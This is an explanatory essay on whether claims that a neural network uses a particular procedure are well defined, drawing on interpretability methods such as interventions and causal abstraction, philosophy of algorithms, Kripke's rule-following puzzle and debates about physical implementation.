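# Whether interpretability claims that a model uses a given procedure are well defined

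## What is claimed when a model is said to use a procedure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a network, alter some of them, and try to explain what the network is doing in terms a person can follow. They often claim that a model uses a particular procedure, for example that it adds numbers by rotating points on a circle. Here, a procedure, or algorithm, is a sequence or arrangement of steps, with intermediate results, that turns inputs into outputs.

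Claims that a model uses a given procedure matter for judging whether an AI system is safe to rely on. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that two models with identical outputs can compute them very differently, so one may keep working in new conditions while the other depends on a shortcut that breaks. Someone who knew which procedure each model used could tell them apart before the failure. This assumes that there is a fact about which procedure a network uses, and it is not obvious what such a fact would consist in.

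### Networks, activations, interventions and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, whether text, an image or a pair of integers, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The activations in each layer feed into the next, and the last layer produces the output.

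Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes a procedure into the network, so researchers have to find out afterwards what procedure, if any, training produced.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each word or word fragment. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons transform the information at a single position. Each of these components adds its output to the list, so the list at any layer equals the encoded input plus all the outputs added so far. This lets a researcher examine what a single head has added.

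Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers have every weight, can repeat any run exactly and can change any number at any point, but still do not understand the system. One could write out a language model as a single enormous formula, but according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), that formula alone would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a specific context. A claim about a procedure is meant to give a shorter description that leaves out most of the arithmetic and keeps the steps that matter.

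Recording activations is not enough to show that a model uses a quantity, because the quantity may be readable from the activations even if the rest of the network makes no use of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap for brains as well as artificial networks. Researchers test for use with an intervention, in which they overwrite some activations during a run and see what changes in the output. The new values may be zeros or, in an interchange intervention, the activations that the network had on a different input.

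With enough interventions, researchers can try to isolate a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they think produces a given behaviour. They commonly test it by measuring how closely it reproduces the full network's performance on a set of examples. The circuit's faithfulness is its degree of agreement with the full network under whichever test they choose.

### Behaviour, procedure and location

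Suppose that a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and gives their sum. One can make three separate claims about it.

A claim about behaviour concerns only which output goes with which input. Given 27 and 35, the network gives 62.

A claim about procedure is about the steps between a model's input and its output. A network that answers 62 when given 27 + 35 might use column addition, adding 7 and 5, writing down 2, carrying 1, and then adding 2, 3 and the carried 1. It might instead add 20 and 30, add 7 and 5, and combine the partial sums 50 and 12. Or it might count up 35 steps from 27.

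A claim about location is about where in the network a computation happens, for instance that the activations of two particular attention heads hold the carry. A description consists of a procedure and a statement of which parts or states of the network correspond to its steps, and an experiment can test it. If those two heads do hold the carry, a researcher can take their activations from a run on 21 and 35, where nothing carries, and insert them into the run on 27 and 35. The output should then fall from 62 to 52.

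The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar division in 1982. He separated three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical realisation of that algorithm. Claims that a model uses a given procedure belong to the second level.

Research papers often locate the part of a network responsible for a behavior without establishing what that part does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the responsible part and interpreting it as separate steps. The first can succeed without the second, because the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet the bird recovers after permanent damage to that region.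 The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so the immediate loss of song was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Language models present the opposite difficulty. When researchers disable some attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore combines the contribution of the disabled heads with the response of the rest of the network.

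Location can also vary while behaviour stays nearly the same. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task, while in another the smallest sufficient set found had five heads. The two models scored 99% and 97% on the task. They may still follow the same procedure, since one procedure can be spread over more or fewer parts.

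### A lookup table that matches a calculator

Two devices can behave identically while using different procedures. A lookup table is the simplest example. Suppose one device adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by column addition, and another stores the answers for all 10,000 ordered pairs and retrieves the right one. Both give the same answer to every sum anyone could enter, so comparing their answers cannot show which device uses which procedure.

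Opening the two devices makes it possible to tell them apart. In the adding device, a single internal state holds the carry for every sum. Of the 10,000 sums, 4,500 involve a carry from the units column, and an engineer who forces that state to zero will lower all 4,500 answers by ten. The table has no such state, and changing its stored answer for 27 and 35 doesn't affect its answer for 28 and 35. Calculating and retrieving therefore differ in how the devices respond to interference, even though their outputs don't reveal the difference. He and colleagues prove a stricter version of this point for a pair of small networks that no number of input–output trials can tell apart.

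Parts of real networks may well resemble the lookup table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a model may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty heuristics, so they distinguish two standards for an explanation. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal mechanisms. Describing the lookup table as an adding device would meet only the behavioural standard.

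Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that explanatory faithfulness is well defined. They hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour in its learned internal structures, and that a researcher's account is faithful to the extent that it matches this explanation. If so, a claim that a model uses a given procedure is either true or false, and the only difficulty is finding out which. The argument is persuasive for the table and the adding device because their internal structures are plainly different. But the argument works only if each network contains a single explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that interpreting a network requires choosing a level of precision and a way to measure it. Two researchers who choose differently might each produce an account that matches the same network by their own standard, and showing that these are versions of a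 single explanation would take a further argument.

### Quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person may always have meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

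Every sum the person has done fits quus as well as it fits addition, and under quus the right answer is now 5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic grants access to all the facts about the person's mind and behaviour, and asks which of them makes it true that the person meant addition. She is not questioning arithmetic or the person's memory. A general instruction learned at school does not answer her, because she can reinterpret its words in the same way.

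The argument doesn't depend on the number 57 or on addition. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) gives a version with lists. Someone who has seen a program turn [2, 3] into [3, 2] will expect it to turn [2, 4, 3] into [3, 4, 2], but a rule that leaves the longer list unchanged fits the example just as well. For any finite set of examples, infinitely many rules fit the examples but differ on other inputs.

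Part of the puzzle does not arise for a neural network. Once training has fixed the weights, the network has a definite output for 68 and 57, even if no one has tried that pair, and an experimenter can run it to find out. Inspection might also uncover the odd clause in quus, as machinery that compares each number with 57 and switches the output to 5. To that extent, looking inside the network helps with quus as it does with the lookup table.

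It does not help with sums that the network can never perform. Every physical system has a limit on the numbers it can handle, and the sceptic can place the departure from addition beyond that limit. Kripke considered and rejected the replies that a person embodies an adding machine and that a person is disposed to give the sum. The debate over dispositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, also applies to machines. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass on Earth can be disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even if it never gets there, so a person can have a disposition that covers sums no one will ever do. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would still be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could do the enormous sums would need a brain the size of the universe. A network extended without limit is likewise a different network, and someone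 has to say which extension counts as a continuation of the original.

David Lewis argued instead that instances of adding resemble one another in a way that instances of quadding do not. He called quadding "worse by a disjunction", and so less eligible to be what anyone means. Many researchers would likewise prefer the simpler rule when describing a network. Boghossian doubted that any notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. A further worry about networks is that training does not always produce what a person would find simple.

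Mistakes raise a related problem. A pupil who always forgets to carry will give 28 for 19 + 19. The pupil could be adding incorrectly or correctly computing a different function, addition without the carry, and the answers would be the same either way. The same question arises for the language models tested in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026). They were almost always right on sums of the lengths that occurred in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Barman and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the models had not acquired the rule of addition, since limits of memory or precision should produce a more gradual decline. This is good evidence against the claim that these models add numbers of any length, but a model could still carry out column addition faithfully on the shorter sums and lack the capacity for longer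 ones. A claim that a network adds therefore needs a stated range of inputs and some account of which outputs count as errors in carrying out the procedure.

### Three ways a claim can fail to be definite

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many of them instead assume informally that activations encode the values of internal variables, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can to some degree understand. These assumptions guide research well enough, but they leave three ways in which a claim that a model uses a procedure can be indefinite.

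It may be unclear what counts as the same procedure. One version of column addition records a carry as 1, and another records it as 10. A third starts with the tens and corrects them after reaching the units. These count as one procedure or three depending on how finely we distinguish procedures. Until someone specifies that, the claim that a network uses ordinary column addition can be true by one standard and false by another.

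The relation between network and procedure may be too loose. To retrieve the answer for 27 and 35, the lookup table must register both numbers, which together determine whether there is a carry. An analyst free to use any translation could define "the carry" as a function of that registered pair, read off a 1, and conclude that the table performs column addition, when in fact the analyst did the arithmetic in the translation. Any useful account of what it takes for a network to carry out a procedure has to exclude such readings. Formal accounts try to do so by requiring that interventions on the network and on the procedure have matching effects.

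Finally, the available evidence may not decide between candidates. Suppose disabling one attention head spoils every sum with a carry and no others. The head may compute the carry, pass on a carry computed elsewhere, or supply something the computation needs. Hu and colleagues recommend using each account to predict which later quantities should change and which should not. Testing these predictions can often rule out some candidates, but it cannot make up for a missing standard of sameness or an overly loose relation, because either one leaves undefined what the experiment is supposed to find.

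A description of a model is admissible if it passes every test researchers have agreed on for the claim at issue. A claim is determinate if it is true under all admissible descriptions or false under all of them, and an explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes the agreed tests. A claim can be determinate even when the explanation is not identifiable. For example, if every admissible description of a network that adds numbers includes a carry, the claim that the network uses a carry is determinately true, even if researchers can't tell from the tests whether it starts with the units or the tens.

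## When do two descriptions give the same procedure?

Most teachers would call column addition the same method whether the carry is recorded as 1 or as 10, and would call counting up a different method. Even when the outputs agree, people ignore some differences between instructions and treat others as making a different procedure. Logicians and computer scientists have tried to define which differences matter for ordinary programs, and the same difficulties arise for trained networks.

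### Programs, algorithms and functions

Yanofsky (2010), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, places algorithms between programs, which are exact instructions in some language, and mathematical functions, which specify only the output for each input. Two programs for mergesort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, can differ in wording but express the same algorithm. Quicksort, which picks one element and separates the smaller elements from the larger, computes the same function by a different algorithm. On this view, an algorithm is a class of programs that count as essentially the same, so defining one requires a rule for when two programs count as the same.

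Parts of such a rule seem safe. Two programs could count as the same if they differ only in the order of two unrelated steps, or if one does two jobs in a single loop and the other uses a loop for each. But it's unclear which other differences the rule should ignore. In the earlier *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky called the sameness of two programs "a subjective decision" and described two extremes. At one, no two programs are the same, so Ann and Bob have different algorithms. At the other, all programs that compute the same function are the same, so mergesort and quicksort are the same algorithm.

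Here, a trained network, including its weights, corresponds to the program. Under the strictest rule, two networks whose weights differed even slightly after training would always count as using different procedures, while the loosest rule would count the lookup table and the adding device as using the same one.

### Moschovakis's definition

The logician Yiannis Moschovakis looked for a principled place to draw the line. Textbooks that define algorithms at all usually identify them with abstract machines, idealised computers that pass through a series of states. Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, asks which machine mergesort would be. Two lines state the algorithm, apart from the definition of merging:

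sort(u) = u, if u has at most one element;
sort(u) = merge(sort(first half of u), sort(second half of u)), otherwise.

Given [3, 1, 4, 2], mergesort sorts the halves into [1, 3] and [2, 4] and merges them into [1, 2, 3, 4]. A machine has to sort the left half first, the right half first, or both at once, but the equations don't specify which. Many different machines therefore qualify equally as mergesort. Calling them equivalent because they all implement mergesort would be circular. The equations alone are still enough to prove that mergesort needs at most n log₂ n comparisons for a list of n elements when n is a power of 2.

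Moschovakis concluded that an algorithm is the mathematical object its equations define, which he calls a recursor. Two recursors are the same algorithm if reordering the equations and renaming their values one-to-one turns one into the other. A procedure that carries 1 and one that carries 10 would then be the same algorithm, provided their remaining equations match. The definition also depends on which operations are taken as given. For mergesort, these are the comparison of two elements and some simple operations on lists.

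Under this strict standard, a procedure that computes an intermediate value once and uses it twice is a different algorithm from one that computes it twice. Moschovakis accepts this and regards the first as an optimisation of the second, but he grants that his relation is "very fine" and that applications also need coarser ones. It may well be too fine for networks. If two attention heads each computed the carry in one model and a single head computed it in another, the models would follow different algorithms by this standard, although many researchers would want to say that both use column addition.

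Moschovakis's case against machines is also open to dispute. In *Algorithms vs. Machines*, Blass and Gurevich reply that a more flexible abstract machine, with several parts working together, can describe mergesort at its natural level of detail. Moschovakis himself writes in *Elementary Recursive Algorithms* that no precise definition of algorithms is generally accepted. He adds that defining a mathematical notion requires a class of objects to represent it and a condition for when two of them represent the same thing. Mathematicians have agreed on such a condition for real numbers, which they can represent by sequences of fractions that close in on a value, but they have not agreed on one for algorithms.

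### The case against a single rule

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise condition could capture the ordinary notion. One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. Modern textbooks divide and keep the remainder, and a variant keeps the distance to the nearest multiple, whether that lies above or below. For 8 and 5, all three give 1:

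| Version | Values computed on the way |
|---|---|
| Subtraction | 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| Remainder | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Distance to nearest multiple | 2, 1, 0 |

Most mathematicians call each of these the Euclidean algorithm. But the subtraction version is slower, though a child who can't yet divide could carry it out. Whether the differences matter depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. Blass and colleagues also consider two ways to apply one program to the output of another. Storing the whole intermediate output is fast but takes a lot of memory. Recomputing each character on demand saves memory but takes longer. An engineer with a tight memory limit has to treat these as two algorithms, while someone with plenty of memory may ignore the difference.

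Their other main argument is that a chain of small changes can turn one algorithm into another. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the piles. This is mergesort if each pile holds one paper, and insertion sort, which everyone considers a different algorithm, if there is only one pile. Making the piles slightly larger hardly seems to change the method, but if each version is the same algorithm as the next, then mergesort is the same algorithm as insertion sort. A precise rule has to separate two neighbouring versions somewhere, perhaps between piles of seven and piles of eight, and the ordinary notion of an algorithm gives no reason to choose that place over another.

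The chain argument supports a weaker conclusion than the argument from purpose. Many useful distinctions have vague borders, and mergesort and insertion sort are still clearly different even if some mixtures of them are neither. But two careful people with different purposes can disagree about a case far from any vague border, and both can be right by their own standards.

### Sameness at a chosen level of detail

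In *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, Yanofsky replies by studying all the rules for sameness together. He considers the ways to exchange programs for others that compute the same function. A looser rule permits more exchanges, and he proves a correspondence between collections of permitted exchanges and the possible levels between programs and functions. This gives up on a single right answer, but "the same algorithm under this rule" can still have a definite meaning.

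Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, doubts that sameness is the right relation. Any program that carries out the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also carries out the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way of finding a remainder. But a program that carries out the remainder version might use long division instead. The subtraction version is therefore a more detailed form of the remainder version. Similarly, "this network finds remainders" and "this network finds remainders by repeated subtraction" may both be true of a network, and a researcher who defends the first does not contradict one who defends the second.

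Dean (2016) is more sceptical. In *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, he argues that people talk about algorithms too loosely for each name to be matched to one mathematical object without an arbitrary choice. For example, a Turing machine has an exact number of states, but it makes little sense to ask how many states Euclid's algorithm has. This is a serious problem for defining Euclid's algorithm. It matters less for a claim about a network, where it can be enough to list the steps and intermediate results that two systems must share.

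The chosen level of description can be too coarse to be informative. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, note that one account of a network's architecture may fit every possible setting of its weights, in which case it gives no information about what training produced. They want interpretations that change when the weights change. To get one, they start with a network whose weights implement a known algorithm and try to preserve the interpretation by limiting how far training can move those weights.

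### Checking a permutation in two ways

A list of three numbers is a permutation of 1 to 3 if it contains 1, 2 and 3 exactly once each, so [3, 1, 2] is a permutation and [1, 2, 2] is not. One way to check is to sort the list and compare it with [1, 2, 3]. Sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3], which matches. Sorting [1, 2, 2] leaves it unchanged, with a 2 where there should be a 3.

Another way to check is to look for duplicates. In [3, 1, 2], comparing 3 with 1, 3 with 2 and 1 with 2 finds no equal pair. Three different numbers chosen from 1, 2 and 3 must include all of them, so the list is a permutation. [1, 2, 2] is not a permutation, because its last two entries are equal.

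The two methods agree on all 27 possible lists, but their intermediate results differ. If an experimenter interrupts the sorting method on [1, 2, 2] and replaces its sorted list with the one from [3, 1, 2], the answer changes from no to yes. The duplicate method has no sorted list to replace, so at this level of detail the two methods are different procedures. A less detailed description, such as "work out whether any number is missing, then answer", covers both.

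Ascending and descending sorts are a harder case. The first turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], and the second turns it into [3, 2, 1], which the checker then compares with the reversed target. Blass and colleagues point out that the two can be seen as one algorithm with its output arranged differently, or as one algorithm applied to two orderings of the numbers. Reversing each intermediate list in one sort also gives the matching list in the other, so any replacement in one has a counterpart in the other. They count as one procedure for a researcher who wants to know whether a network sorts at all, but as two for a researcher who plans to alter the largest number by overwriting a particular activation, because that requires knowing which end of the list the number is on.

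### Comparing networks through their implementations

Sun and Toneva, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two networks' procedures without first identifying either one. They define an interpretation as a procedure described at a fixed level of detail. Its implementations are all the circuits it correctly describes, meaning that interventions on the circuit and on the description have matching effects. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. To assess approximate equivalence, Sun and Toneva measure how far any implementation in either set lies from the closest one in the other.

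Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate the answer with an algorithm called Congruity. It takes two models and makes variants of each by altering components that do not affect the behaviour under study. It then checks whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness here means how well a linear map, one that forms weighted sums, can convert one set of activations into the other. After n rounds of two comparisons each, with s of them won by a model's own variant, the score is

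Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, the other model is effectively another variant. A model's own variant should then win about half the comparisons, which makes s equal to n and the score 1. If the interpretations are unrelated, the model's own variant should win nearly every time, and the score falls towards 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this where they knew the answer. They wrote six solutions to the permutation task for lists of ten numbers, four that sort the list and two that look for repeated entries, and converted each into a transformer. They then trained 100 variants of each solution, with between two and six layers, under a constraint meant to preserve the original procedure. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Models built from the same solution scored high against each other. Models built from different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and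 pairs of one sorting model and one repeat-finding model averaged 0.01. If variants of the same solution won at least half the comparisons in every case, these averages correspond to winning about 79% and 99.5% of them.

The method recovered the intended grouping and also detected that two different sorting solutions have something in common. It doesn't settle the question about ascending and descending sorts, because only one of the four sorting solutions is described as sorting in descending order, and the four also differ in what they do next. One checks that the gaps between neighbours are equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The 0.43 combines all these differences. Reversing a list is a linear map, so two networks that differed only in the direction of their sorted lists should look very similar by this measure.

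The grouping also depends on a judgement about which features matter. One of the two duplicate-finding solutions replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, so [3, 1, 2] becomes [2, 0, 1], and then looks for repeats. Those counts are the positions the numbers would take in a sorted list. Someone interested in how a network orders numbers could reasonably place this solution closer to the sorting solutions.

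The next test used two sizes of GPT-2 and several sizes of Pythia, a separate model family. The task was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found one circuit for this task in both GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by overwriting attention heads outside the known circuit, then compared activations on 200 sentences. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two of the smaller Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

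This agrees with the earlier findings but is weaker evidence than the permutation test. The earlier circuits were used both to generate the variants and to judge the result. Models in one family also share much of their design and training, which could make their activations similar even if they use different procedures.

### Why the level has to be fixed

One might hope to drop the reference to a level of detail and say that two networks use the same procedure if some description makes them match. In an appendix, Sun and Toneva prove that this makes any two models with the same outputs equivalent. They give three constructions, which the two permutation checkers can illustrate:

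- Describe each checker in a single step, from the list straight to the answer. The two descriptions are identical.
- Build a third network that runs both checkers side by side and averages their answers. Sorting and duplicate-finding are now both correct descriptions of one network.
- Suppose each checker has a spare component that never affects its answer. Mathematically, a single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers, so the spare component of one checker can stand for all the intermediate results of the other. This gives a one-to-one translation between the checkers that passes the formal test.

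Sun and Toneva conclude that a useful notion of equivalence has to restrict both the level of detail and the permitted alignment maps, which are the functions that translate a network's activations into the intermediate values of a procedure. The drawback is that one network then has different correct interpretations at different levels of detail.

In practice, the choice of variants determines how finely procedures are distinguished. Altering a component to make a variant treats that component as not part of the procedure. A researcher who allows more alterations will therefore count more models as using the same procedure, just as Yanofsky's looser rules permit more exchanges of programs. Researchers can then use congruity to test whether two models match under that choice, but not whether the choice was right. The test also depends on the variants being representative of the possible implementations.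 If they all inherit an incidental feature of the network they came from, two models with the same procedure will look different.

The linear measure of similarity is the other large assumption. Suppose one network represents numbers as positions along a line and another represents them as points on a circle. No linear map turns the first into the second, so the networks could seem far apart even if they went on to apply the same steps. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that linear comparison may fail for activations with a complicated geometry, and their theory permits other measures. It also assumes that activations reveal whatever differences between implementations count. Even then, their upper limit on how different two interpretations can be is

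spread of the first interpretation's implementations + spread of the second's + distance between the models' activations + error terms,

where the spread is the greatest distance between any two implementations of one interpretation. If an interpretation permits very varied implementations, this limit is large, and close agreement between two models' activations guarantees little about their procedures.

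### Should an algorithm be short?

Even at a fixed level of detail, a description can be as large as the network. Under Sun and Toneva's formal definition, a circuit is a correct interpretation of itself, which they admit is not very useful. Their glossary adds an informal condition that an interpretation is a causal graph "much smaller" than the model's own. Suppose a model checks whether a list of ten whole numbers from 1 to 10 contains each number once. There are ten billion possible lists, and a table of all the answers would describe the model's behaviour perfectly. "Sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10" describes the same behaviour in one line, and only this description looks like the discovery of an algorithm.

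Enforcing the condition requires counting the length of each operation as well as the number of steps. The single-step description from list to answer has the smallest graph, but its one step contains the entire network. An operation's length depends on which operations one takes as given, as in Moschovakis's definition. Sorting is a single instruction in a language that includes it, but a longer program in one that offers only comparisons. Stored data must also be counted, because a short instruction can rely on a large amount of it. "Find the list in the table and return the answer beside it" relies on a table with ten billion entries.

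## What must hold for a network to carry out a procedure?

Even when a procedure is stated exactly, at a fixed level of detail, we still need to say what must be true of a particular network for it to carry out that procedure. Philosophers call the relation between a computation and a physical system that carries it out "implementation". They debated it long before anyone looked for algorithms inside trained networks, and much of the debate was about how to define implementation so that it excludes things like rocks, which hardly anyone believes are computing.

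### Pairing states with states

On Hilary Putnam's account from the 1960s, the simplest one, a system implements a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that whenever one computational state leads to another, a physical state paired with the first leads to one paired with the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the weakness of this "simple mapping account" with a rock in the morning sun. The rock warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we pair T and T+2 with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1. A device that keeps reversing its own output goes through the same sequence, so on this account the rock implements the same computation.

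Putnam later turned this weakness into a general argument against the view that having a mind is a matter of carrying out the right computation (*Representation and Reality*, 1988). Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the steps of the argument for finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which.

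1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it.
2. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Let s1 be the collection of all total states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s7. By step 1, no total state belongs to two collections.
3. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B. In seven steps it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
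4. Define a as "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "in s2, s4 or s6".
5. During those seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, exactly as the automaton requires.

The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, so every ordinary object implements all of them. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that a system with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with that behaviour. If he was right, saying that a network uses a certain procedure would add nothing to a description of its behaviour.

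Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion more quickly, and repeated it in a 1992 book. On the textbook definition, something is a digital computer if we can treat its states as 0s and 1s, and we can treat almost anything that way. Searle argued that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements would match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. A big enough wall would match every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle thought a tighter definition could probably block this result. His deeper objection was that someone has to assign the 0s and 1s, because they are not physical properties, as mass is. In his view, therefore, no physical fact could make a brain a computer.

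### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's pairing covers only a trace, the record of a single run, which here is what the rock happened to do between 12:00 and 12:07. In slightly different weather, the rock might have left the required sequence after two minutes. If the automaton also has rules that take C to D and D to E, which this run never used, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Chalmers requires the pairing to support counterfactuals, meaning that if the system were in a state paired with C, however it got there, it would go on to a state paired with D.

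Bishop (2002) replied to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count* by defending a weaker result, that over a finite period every open system goes through the trace of an automaton running a program. Whatever this implies about minds, it doesn't affect claims that a network uses a given procedure, because those claims cover a range of inputs rather than one run.

Supporting the right counterfactuals is a weak requirement on its own. Chalmers shows that a system with just a clock and a dial can meet it for every automaton without input. The clock goes through a series of states whatever happens around it. The dial, which could be marks on a rock, stays at whatever setting it has. When the dial is at 1, the clock's successive states stand for one run of the automaton. At 2, they stand for a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and further settings are added until every state has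 a counterpart.

Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. Suppose one machine always outputs zero, and another tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless. Give the first machine a dial and a memory that records all its inputs. Each record determines which state the prime-testing machine would have reached after the same inputs, so an analyst can pair the record with that state. Every counterfactual then holds, and the first machine counts as testing for primes. This has the same fault as reading a carry off a lookup table, because the analyst does the computation when making the pairing.

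Chalmers therefore treats the state of a computation as a list of components, each with its own rule for what comes next, and requires each component to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must be able to vary independently, and every combination of their states must lead to the correct next combination. A system in which each region only keeps its own record of inputs fails this test, because a region's next state usually has to depend on the states of neighbouring regions.

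One kind of false implementation is still possible. If each of three regions copies the contents of all three at every step, an analyst can still construct a suitable pairing, but the system triples in size each time and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks even this imaginary system should not count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule of the computation but leaves the details open.

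He also admits that his requirement may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place, so the value has no region of its own. But if components can overlap without restriction, any system that passes when we treat its state as a single whole will also pass component by component, so the requirement excludes no additional systems. Neural networks raise the same difficulty, because one activation often contributes to several quantities.

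### AND gates and OR gates

A system can meet all of these conditions for two different computations. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe an electrical gate whose output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) only when both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
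| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column is the truth table for AND and the fourth is the truth table for OR. The gate's physical behaviour is the same on both readings, and so are all its counterfactuals. Some operations, such as NOT, stay the same when we exchange the labels, and a circuit made only of such gates computes the same function either way. But a gate that outputs 1 when its inputs are the same becomes one that outputs 1 when they differ.

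Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, argues that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* retells his example of one system that controls an arm in two settings. In the first, the arm moves if either of two sensors is active, and we would call the system an OR gate. In the second, the arm moves only if both are active, and we would call the same system an AND gate. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf instead appeal, where necessary, to the function that a system serves in its wider surroundings. Another option is to identify the computation with the exact voltages, but then two AND gates that run at different voltages would compute different functions.

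Much of the labelling problem disappears for a network that adds, because everyone agrees on what the input and output symbols mean. Intermediate values still have no agreed labels. A unit that is active only when two conditions hold computes AND if "active" means 1, and the negation of AND if "active" means 0. But anyone who switches that label must also change the next step to match. The two procedures then differ only by a one-to-one renaming, so they count as the same even by Moschovakis's strict standard. The choice of labels therefore matters little for claims about a whole procedure. It matters more for a claim about one component, such as "this unit computes AND", if nobody has said what the unit's inputs and output stand for.

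### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns the demands for counterfactuals and separate parts into a condition that researchers can test on a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes causal abstraction as an account of implementation, using the mathematics in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023).

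A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Running the model means starting with the inputs and computing values until every variable has one. In the simplest kind of intervention, an experimenter replaces some mechanisms with constants, which fixes those variables at chosen values regardless of the values of the others. A network is a causal model whose variables are activations, and a procedure is one whose variables are inputs, intermediate results and outputs.

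Let L be the network and H the procedure. Write Run(L) for the values that result from running L, and Lᵢ for L after intervention i. Two maps connect the models. The state map τ translates values of the network's variables into values of the procedure's variables, and its part for intermediate values is the alignment map. The intervention map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the procedure. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

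τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

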